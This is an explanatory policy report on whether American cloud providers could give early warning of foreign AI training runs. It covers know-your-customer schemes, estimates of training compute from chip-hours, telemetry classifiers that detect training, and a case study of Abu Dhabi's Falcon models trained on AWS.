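# Cloud providers as chokepoints for monitoring AI development abroad

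## Why cloud companies might know first

Cloud providers rent out the computers in their data centres over the internet and charge customers for the hours they use. Many companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are customers. The largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are American. Training a powerful AI model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a developer abroad who does not own that many may well rent them from one of these companies. Some researchers and officials conclude that an American cloud provider could know about a foreign model well before its release, and could tell the US government.

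The idea treats the cloud as a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few firms that watching or stopping them affects nearly everyone who depends on it. It is appealing because a building full of chips, which somebody has to order, power and pay for, is easier to notice than research ideas and code crossing borders.

### What a training run consumes

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The developer feeds in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens, running continuously for days to months to produce a model.

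Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. One arithmetic operation on real numbers is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

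The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more operations. The rule leaves out some of the calculation, and for models that use only some of their parameters on any given token, only the active ones count. It is still accurate enough to tell a large run from a small one. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

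*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) estimates how many chips a developer would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that year. It assumes that the developer uses Nvidia H100s, then the leading AI chip, which perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a real run achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Finishing in 60 days would take at least 48,000 of these chips wired together in one cluster, and renting them at $5 per chip-hour would cost at least $350 million. By the same arithmetic, the model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2,900 chips for 60 days and costs some $21 million. Chips have become faster since, so the counts would be lower today.

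### Why developers rent

A company that needs 48,000 chips also needs a building, cooling and a power supply to match, and staff to keep it all running. Most developers do not want to spend that much on a data centre before they have a product. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who holds and uses the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of it rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

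Some AI developers outside America also rely on American companies for compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) observed in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had partnered with large American companies to get compute. Their example was Mistral, a French company that had presented itself as a European national champion.

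These customers mostly buy infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means they rent computing, storage and networking rather than pay to use someone else's finished chatbot. Because they run their own code on their own data, a cloud company can host a training run without knowing what the model will be able to do.

The few largest cloud providers are called hyperscalers, though analysts often include Meta, which owns a vast number of chips but has no cloud business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller specialist clouds and then rents it out to its own customers, so the company that owns a chip can be different from the company that knows the customer.

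### Where the argument comes from

In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit, proposed that the US government extend banking's know-your-customer (KYC) checks to cloud providers. Banks must establish who a customer is and who owns it, and report suspicious cases. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers do the same for anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and adjusting the threshold as training methods improved.

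Above that threshold, the provider would verify the company and its owners, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and report customers who fitted a government-defined "high-risk" profile. One suggested sign of high risk was a request for much more compute than developers typically used for the most advanced existing models. A provider could therefore give early warning simply by noticing such an order.

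Egan and Heim wanted to provide warning and also to close a gap in export controls, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could at that time legally rent one. They nevertheless opposed a blanket ban on such rentals. A company that buys a chip can combine it with others out of American sight, whereas a provider can cut off access to a rented chip and has a record of how much computing power it supplied. They feared that a ban would push Chinese customers towards domestic or third-country suppliers, and that the United States would lose both the business and the ability to monitor their computing use.

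Two months later, Heim and Egan sent a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. They called the American lead in cloud computing "a useful chokepoint for strategic oversight and control". They wrote that KYC would reveal if a company from a country of concern contracted for a record amount of compute, and BIS could then intervene.

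The December comment also extended the idea to customers below the threshold. Every six months, American providers would report to the Commerce Department how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small rentals by companies in China might mean that a developer was splitting a large project to stay under the threshold, a practice called structuring in banking. It might also mean that Chinese companies were sending smaller jobs abroad to free chips at home for training. In that case, the rentals would be indirect evidence of training in China, although ordinary business growth could produce the same rise.

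By March 2024 the claim was no longer limited to foreign developers. Heim and colleagues wrote that KYC in the cloud industry could help governments better identify sudden advances in AI capabilities and respond faster.

### The six conditions

None of these authors set the argument out premise by premise, and none of them claimed that cloud monitoring would catch everything. Written as a chain, the case for early warning, meaning information that reaches a government while a model is still being planned or trained, rests on six conditions:

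1. A powerful model needs much compute.
2. The foreign developer rents that compute.
3. The provider is under the government's jurisdiction.
4. The provider can recognise the training run.
5. The information reaches the government in time.
6. The government can act on it.

All six must hold for the same training run, so the overall case can be weak even if each step looks likely. For illustration, if each had a 90 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, all six would hold about 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, that falls to about 26 per cent.

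Failures look different to the government depending on where they occur. If the model needed little compute, or the developer owned its chips or rented them from a company beyond American reach, no American provider has anything unusual to report. This is the worst failure, because the government would see the same thing if nobody were training a model. If the provider cannot recognise the training run, the evidence stays in its billing records, where the developer looks like any other large customer. If the report is late, the government learns of the model at about the same time as everyone else. If the government has no means of stopping the project, an accurate warning still gives it time to strengthen its defences or talk to allies.

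The claim that powerful AI requires large amounts of compute has good support for the small group of most capable models. Heim and colleagues estimate that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, and researchers have found in many areas of AI that performance improves predictably as training compute rises. But *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take an eighth as much two years later, about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a threshold that had not been lowered would miss it.

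Developers who follow the leaders can also take shortcuts. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed roughly equally well. Egan reports that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's outputs. Specialised systems can stay far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of that amount.

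Heim and colleagues argue that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with enormous clusters, who will remain easy to find. That seems right, but it means that monitoring large rentals is much more useful to a government that wants to know who may be about to take the lead than to one worried about a particular dangerous ability, which a second or third developer can reach later with a fraction of the chips.

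Acting on a warning can also make later warnings less likely. A provider can cut off a rented cluster in the middle of a run, but no government can do that to chips it has already allowed to be exported. Each time a government uses this power, however, it gives other foreign developers a reason to stop renting from American companies, which the warnings depend on. Egan and Heim saw this danger and recommended that the United States bring other countries into the scheme. Their December comment adds that customers would not leave at once, because some laws require data to stay in a particular place and nearby data centres offer faster connections. Neither reason would do much to keep a developer who had planned from the start for the possibility of being cut off.

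Figures collected every six months can miss a 60-day run until it is over. Heim and Egan proposed that providers also set alerts when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a run proceeds at an even pace for 60 days and ends exactly at the threshold, those alerts come on days 30 and 48. The second leaves twelve days for the provider to check the customer and for officials to decide what to do. Providers can learn of a large run earlier, when the customer orders the chips. Heim and Egan reported that in 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and that a cluster of tens of thousands often had to be designed for the purpose. Requiring providers to report these contracts could give months of notice, rather than the weeks given by reports based on accumulated use.

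### Who owns the chips and where they stand

Data can partly show whether AI developers abroad are likely to be renting computing power from an American provider, as long as a data centre's location is distinguished from its ownership. A government has jurisdiction over what happens on its own soil, and it may also claim jurisdiction over its own companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of claim a "jurisdictional hook". A Microsoft data centre in Sweden, for example, is subject to Swedish law because it is in Sweden, and can also be subject to American law because an American company runs it. The two governments may want different things, and a legal claim gives a government actual control only if the company cooperates or the government can force it to.

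Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate converts different chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent.

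The 71 per cent includes chips that a foreign developer could not rent, namely Meta's and those that Google, Microsoft and Amazon keep for their own models and products. Epoch AI could not say whether renting or internal use takes more. The figure also leaves out American cloud companies below the top five, such as CoreWeave. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

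The newest estimate of where AI compute is located, which Epoch AI made from customs records in October 2026, is that 72 per cent of the compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count of large installations, found around 75 and 15 per cent for March 2025. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the compute, but the similarity to the 72 per cent located in America is a coincidence. Some of those companies' chips are abroad, and some of the chips in America belong to other firms.

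In most countries, developers who want to rent AI computing power domestically have few options. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large connected data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had equipment suited to training.

Data centres outside the United States often have American operators. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned projects outside the country, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of them by number and 48 per cent by investment, and 56 per cent by investment among projects reported to involve AI. Investment is a rough proxy for computing power, used because few projects publish their chip counts. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total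 investment, so the American share could be higher than 48 per cent. They also counted as operators some companies, such as Equinix, that mainly provide space and power for other firms' machines and so know less about a training run than AWS does.

Given these shares, a developer looking for a large cluster to rent will probably end up dealing with an American company, but this is much less certain for a developer who would rather avoid one. If 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's AI compute, the total is about 20 million, and the 29 per cent outside the five hyperscalers is nearly 6 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days needs 48,000 H100-equivalents. The compute outside the hyperscalers is scattered among many owners, some of them American, and much of it is busy with other work, but in total it would be enough for about 120 such runs at once.

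## What a cloud company can see of a customer's training run

When a foreign developer does rent from an American provider, the provider still has to recognise that it is hosting a large training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case that providers can do this. It compares them with airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to people who break the rules, and proposes four roles for them: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

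### The four roles

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update their machines, keep customers' work separate and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly too weak against state-backed hackers. Security does little to reveal a training run, but it matters for early warning because anyone who steals a finished model doesn't need to train one, so there is no run to detect.

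As a record keeper, the provider stores information that it mostly already collects for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. The records are most useful after an incident, when investigators want to know who trained a particular model. Nobody has to analyse them as they come in, but they give early warning only if somebody checks them during the run.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier actively checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much compute it uses. Checking particular facts about the customer's code or data is much harder. If a developer declares that it is training several small models and no large one, the provider compares that declaration with the pattern of use and refers any mismatch to the regulator.

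As an enforcer, the provider limits or cuts off a customer's access, either because a regulator orders it to or because the customer has broken the provider's terms. Providers can easily close an account, but they can't currently block one particular model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running.

Reporting to a government is a separate duty, and the law determines when a provider may or must do it. Heim and colleagues would let providers keep most information private unless they suspect a violation, though they accept that regulators may want reports on every very large training run. Early warning depends on these broader reports, because a foreign developer can train a powerful model without violating anything. The provider must also be willing to look, and one that has invested in the developer has a reason not to, since it profits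 from the developer's progress.

### What the provider knows without opening the customer's data

Cloud providers already have much of the useful information in their business systems. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and learned that providers often collect technical data from their machines and networks to understand customers' jobs and improve the service. The table, based on their account, lists what each kind of information shows and whether the provider still has it when the customer rents a bare machine and runs all the software on it.

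| Information | What it shows | On a bare machine |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Available |
| Type and number of chips, and how they are networked | The largest job the customer could run | Available |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on total compute | Available |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | Available |
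| Power draw | How hard the machines are working, and in what rhythm | Available |
| Activity of the chip's cores and memory | What kind of job it is, and a better estimate of compute | Hard to collect |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer is actually making | Unavailable, as on other machines |

A provider can trust some of this information more than the rest. A customer can falsify a name or an address but can hardly falsify the number of chips it has rented, because the provider set them up. A provider may therefore know the size of a job much better than whose job it is, especially if the customer is a reseller. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

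### From chip-hours to FLOP

The provider can estimate a customer's total compute from its bills:

compute in FLOP ≈ chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is well below 100 per cent in training because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because runs stop when hardware fails.

Heim and Egan's example of a cluster of 48,000 H100s running for 60 days shows how the estimate works. Sixty days is 1,440 hours, so the customer's bill covers 69 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could supply at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 40 per cent utilisation Heim and Egan assumed, the total is almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 executive order.

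The provider cannot tell utilisation from the bill, and its estimate of the training compute is proportional to utilisation. At 20 per cent the same rental yields 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 60 per cent it yields 1.5 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent in one of their examples, which would put this customer at 8.5 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The provider could therefore place the customer on either side of the threshold using reasonable assumptions.

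Peak speed is uncertain too, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers. A provider that assumes the wrong format can misjudge peak speed by a factor of two, before accounting for utilisation.

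Errors of this size make little difference when a provider is looking for its largest customers, who use hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as ordinary ones, but they matter a great deal under a rule with a sharp threshold. A cautious provider could assume 100 per cent utilisation and flag every customer whose chips could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP. It would then flag any customer with about 19,300 H100s for 60 days, though at 40 per cent utilisation that customer would use only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

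Measurements from the machines narrow the estimate of how much computing a training run used. Counters on the chips record how many instructions the chips have executed, and the flow of data to and from memory gives a second estimate. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the amount of computing.

Even an exact count of the compute a customer used covers all of its work, including small experiments, abandoned runs, adjustments to finished models and serving those models to the public. The total is therefore an upper limit on the customer's largest single training run on those machines. It also leaves out any part of a run done at another provider, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total.

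### How training differs from other work

In a large training run, thousands of chips split the work in each round of prediction and adjustment, and they must exchange results before continuing. Heim and Egan expect this to produce regular bursts of heavy traffic among the chips, with little data entering or leaving the cluster.

Serving a finished model (inference) needs much less coordination than training. The provider or developer can run many copies of the model, each on a small group of chips, in different data centres. The copies constantly exchange traffic with users at many internet addresses, and this traffic falls when those users sleep. Training runs are also interrupted, mostly by faults, but the interruptions do not follow a daily pattern.

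Power readings show a similar contrast. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) describes training an image classifier on eight machines with eight chips each. Each machine drew about 2.5 kilowatts while starting up, then about 5.8 kilowatts during training. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), chips serving a language model switch rapidly between reading prompts, writing answers, and waiting. Reading a prompt is intensive work, while writing the answer takes less power.

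Training and serving also look different in the power use of a whole data centre. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites research on cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 per cent of the power capacity spare at its peaks, because so many machines peaked together. Serving left about 21 per cent spare, because machines answering different users peak at different times.

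Scientific computing is harder to separate from training by traffic alone, because a large simulation can also occupy many connected chips for a long time and exchange little data with the outside world. Numerical precision helps, since most scientific programs need more precise numbers than AI does, and some chips can count operations by precision. But Heim and colleagues caution that providers do not usually monitor individual customers so closely. Precision is also a poor way to tell training from serving, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, since both can use low-precision numbers.

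Training and serving may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, the model writes many answers and the developer's software adjusts it towards those that score well, so much of the work is generating text, as in serving. A provider would therefore have to keep retesting any method of distinguishing the two that works today.

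### Can software recognise a training run?

Researchers have trained classifiers, programs that sort jobs into categories, on readings from real machines. Heim and colleagues cite one that identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95 per cent accuracy, using a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubted it would be as accurate in a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software and on few types of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

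Two experiments from 2026 had lower error rates. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, each taken once a second. Its data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

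Their classifier judged from 30-second stretches whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, catching 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of everything else. When the researchers left one chip model out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99 per cent, which suggests that a provider would not need to start again with each new chip.

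Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 from outside the machine, using a probe clamped around its supply cable. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw as the chip updated the model's parameters, a step in which moving data limits the chip's speed.

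Both teams also tested deliberately disguised training, and their classifiers missed more of it in the hardest cases.

Even with a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent, most of the classifier's alarms could be false, because most customers are not training large models. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are training runs. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report, the classifier would flag nearly all 20 runs and about 30 other jobs. A provider could reduce false alarms by combining weeks of readings, as long as the classifier did not make the same mistake about the same job every time. It could also ignore every job below a certain size. Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, so staff could review each of those cases and ask the customer for an explanation.

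Somebody must also set the confidence level at which the classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every run, and a provider to want fewer so as not to bother legitimate customers. A provider that operates the system will probably choose fewer false alarms unless a rule sets the level.

The larger uncertainty is whether these results hold at scale. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight, whereas a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs tens of thousands. Large runs may be easier to recognise, because Rahman and Tajdari found that communication between chips gave their classifier more evidence. But neither experiment shows what the error rates would be in a working cloud running customers' own software. The classifiers also label small adjustments to an existing model as training, so a provider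 needs the estimate of total compute to tell whether a detected run is large enough to matter.

### What stays hidden

A provider that has correctly identified a large training run still knows little about the model, because total compute alone does not show how large the model is or how much data it was trained on. A run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

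Providers also can't tell from chip usage what the training data contains or what the model is for. A chatbot for banks and a system for military planners can use the same number of chips for the same number of days. The 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and colleagues observed that the order gave no method for verifying what developers reported, and that providers could not check the training data without looking at it. Providers can ask what a model is for, but Heim and Egan acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify the answer.

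The provider also can't directly observe the model's abilities. Training compute is only a rough guide to them, and developers can improve them after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model can do better on a task by producing many attempts or a longer chain of reasoning, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. A provider that watched only the original training would miss that improvement. Somebody has to test the model to learn what it can do, and renting out the machines doesn't in itself give the provider the right to test it.

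### Managed services, bare machines and confidential computing

How much a provider sees depends partly on how much of the software it runs. In a managed service, the provider installs its own control software on each machine and often handles security, network settings and job scheduling as well, so it is well placed to monitor chip activity. On a bare machine, the customer is responsible for all the software, and the provider loses easy access to chip activity. The provider still controls the network and can measure power use and network traffic from outside the machine.

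This difference affects the classifiers because the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used pass through software on the machine, so they are only as trustworthy as whoever controls that software. An external probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested avoids this problem, and a cloud provider, unlike a distant regulator, already has physical access to the machines. Fitting and maintaining probes across a large data centre would still be a lot of work.

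Providers often divide a managed physical machine into several virtual ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that this hides low-level readings and makes it harder to tell which customer is doing the computing. This is mostly not a problem for large training runs because, as Heim and Egan note, customers do not usually share AI chips.

Even in a managed service, the provider does not normally read the customer's code or data. Its terms generally allow access only with the customer's permission, for maintenance, or when the law requires it. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier to these contractual limits by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

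Confidential computing changes little for monitoring based on the size of a training run. The provider still knows which chips it rented out and for how long, and it still supplies the power and runs the network. But it cannot look inside the system, even when a government orders it to. Heim and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because foreign customers may trust an American provider more if it has nothing sensitive to hand over. The same protection would hinder a government that had been warned about a large run and wanted the provider to find out what the model was for.

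The technology could also give a government information it cannot get now. A trusted execution environment can issue a signed statement about a job without exposing the rest of it, so a developer might prove which dataset it used, how much compute it consumed or how its model scored on a safety test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes these methods as a way to satisfy regulators without revealing code or data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated them in commercial use. The methods also require the customer's cooperation, and a foreign developer has little reason to offer such proof to an American agency unless the provider makes it a condition of renting the chips.

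## A Middle Eastern developer trains a language model on AWS

In September 2023 the White House was considering making cloud companies report any customer who bought more than a set amount of computing power. Matsakis (2023), in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, broke the news for Semafor and gave the example of a Middle Eastern company that starts building a powerful large language model on AWS. The reporting requirement would, in theory, give American authorities an early warning.

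The situation the rule addresses arose before the rule existed. On 6 September, 16 days before Matsakis published her story, a research institute in Abu Dhabi released a language model that it had trained on AWS using about 4,000 chips.

### The Falcon models

The Technology Innovation Institute is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council. A TIME article carried by Readly (2024) describes the council as an arm of the Abu Dhabi government and the source of the funding. The "company in the Middle East" was therefore a state body. In 2023 the institute released three language models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, named Falcon after the national bird of the United Arab Emirates.

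The institute rented its chips because the cloud was cheaper than a dedicated supercomputer, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023). The institute also accepted slower connections between chips and the version of Nvidia's A100 chip with less memory, which was easier to get. AWS says in a post for public-sector customers that another government's project, Singapore's SEA-LION family of models for South-East Asian languages, was also trained entirely on AWS.

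The institute published enough about Falcon 40B for anyone to work out how hard the chips were working. Its technical summary on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives a start date of December 2022 and a duration of two months. The copy in Microsoft Azure's *tiiuae-falcon-40b* adds that the institute used 384 A100s through SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for machine learning. The model has 40 billion parameters and the institute trained it on 1 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the run took

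6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that the institute used. Over 60 days, 384 of them could perform

384 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The run therefore achieved about 39 per cent of the chips' peak performance. "Two months" is a round figure, and the result would be 42 per cent for a run of 55 days or 36 per cent for one of 65 days.

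Falcon 180B was a much larger project. Almazrouei and colleagues put its training compute at 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of thumb gives the same total for the model's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) reports about 7 million chip-hours of training, which implies that the chips ran at an average of 48 per cent of their peak speed.

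| Model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A100 chips | Chip time | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10²² | 384 | About two weeks | 43% |
| Falcon 40B | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 384 | About two months | 39% |
| Falcon 180B | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Up to 4,096 | About 7 million chip-hours | 48% |

These differences matter to a provider that has to estimate compute from usage. If Amazon had assumed that Falcon 180B ran as efficiently as Falcon 40B, it would have estimated the larger model's compute at about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly a fifth too low, even though the customer, the cloud and the type of chip were the same for both models.

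The cost is less clear. According to the TIME article, the model that the institute trained on 4,000 chips cost several million dollars. Over 7 million chip-hours, that is roughly a dollar an hour, far below the $5 that Heim and Egan assumed for the faster H100. Amazon may have given a large discount, or the figure may omit some costs.

### What Amazon knew

Amazon knew more about Falcon than it could have learned from its billing records. The clearest evidence is *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, a post on Amazon's blog that Almazrouei wrote with two AWS employees. It names the customer and the model, and gives the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of chips. In the Falcon paper's acknowledgements, the institute's researchers also thank one of those employees, Olivier Cruchant, and his team for support "throughout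 the project".

This suggests that a provider may first learn of a large run from its own engineers. A customer who wants thousands of chips to work together usually needs help, which is hard to get without explaining the job. Almazrouei and colleagues also found that Falcon's training runs were unreliable unless all the chips shared one spine, a central section of the data centre's network. A customer with this requirement can't quietly assemble a cluster from whatever machines are free.

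Amazon's systems also held detailed readings from the run. To avoid paying for idle chips, the institute used CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, to track how busy the processors and memory were and to set alarms for when use fell too low. A provider could use readings like these to recognise training. Amazon's storage service also held the training data and the saved copies of the model, though Amazon would not normally read them.

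In an interview quoted in *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. The Falcon 40B run used 384 chips, too few to count among these orders. According to Heim and Egan, customers usually had to negotiate for more than 512 chips, so the run was below that threshold too.

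The Falcon runs are good evidence of what a provider knows about a cooperative customer, but they don't test whether Amazon could detect a secret project, because the institute wanted publicity. Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary general, decided to give Falcon 180B away because he thought the boost to the country's reputation would be enough in return. Amazon also benefited from the attention, since it offered the models to its own customers. The hypothetical becomes worrying mainly when the customer is not cooperative. A developer with something to hide could rent through a reseller, refuse technical help, run its own software on bare-metal servers or divide the work among several providers.

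### How much notice there was

The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) released Falcon 180B on 6 September 2023, and Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* confirms the date. The earliest public advance notice to include a figure was probably a post on Amazon's blog, in which Almazrouei et al. wrote that the institute was already training "the next Falcon LLM" on 3,136 A100s.

The post dates from about 7 June 2023. It said the existing Falcon models would be in Amazon's catalogue "starting June 7th". An AWS press release, reprinted in CXOToday as *TII trains its state-of-the-art LLM Falcon 40B on AWS*, announced that Falcon 40B was available "today" and pointed readers to Almazrouei's post. There are 91 days between 7 June and 6 September, so anyone in Washington who read Amazon's blog had about three months' notice without any reporting rule.

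An analyst could have roughly estimated the training compute from the number of GPUs. At 45 per cent of peak, 3,136 A100s perform about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP a day. If the analyst had guessed that the run would last 100 days, the estimate would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the final figure and 16 times the compute of Falcon 40B. The length of the run was hard to guess because the paper gave neither a start nor an end date.

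Amazon itself could have given more notice, because training of Falcon 180B was probably under way by early March 2023, six months before the model's release. Almazrouei and colleagues write that they began training the series in December 2022, finished in the first half of 2023, and trained Falcon 7B after the two larger models. According to Hugging Face's *Falcon-7B*, that run was in early March. Since the institute was still training the next Falcon in June, "after" can only refer to the order in which the runs started. The chip time is consistent with an early March start, since seven million chip-hours between then and the end of June average about 2,400 chips, which is plausible for a cluster that grew to 4,096.

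There were earlier signs of preparation. The institute started work on its training software and data in August 2022. Late that year it tested a model with 147 billion parameters, far more than Falcon 40B would have, on 256 chips. It also used Amazon's machines to filter petabytes of web pages, and one data-preparation job occupied 257 machines at once. Many businesses process data on this scale, so the filtering alone would have been weak evidence, but together with the test it was a reasonable sign that the customer intended to train a large model.

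The institute had finished training by 30 June at the latest, at least 68 days before the release. Even a report written after training had ended would have reached Washington more than two months before the public got the model. Falcon 40B followed a similar course. Its training ended around February, and it topped Hugging Face's public ranking in May. A report written after training would have come too late to count as an early warning, however. This matters when the developer belongs to a state, because a government can use a finished model privately for as long as it likes and may never release it.

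How useful the notice was depends on how good the model was. Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. Epoch AI, using a range of benchmarks, ranks it sixth of the 23 models it was tracking at the time of release. It now ranks 213th of 248. Washington would have learned of a strong model that was somewhat behind the leaders. A rule with the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed Falcon 180B, because its training used less than 4 per cent of that amount.

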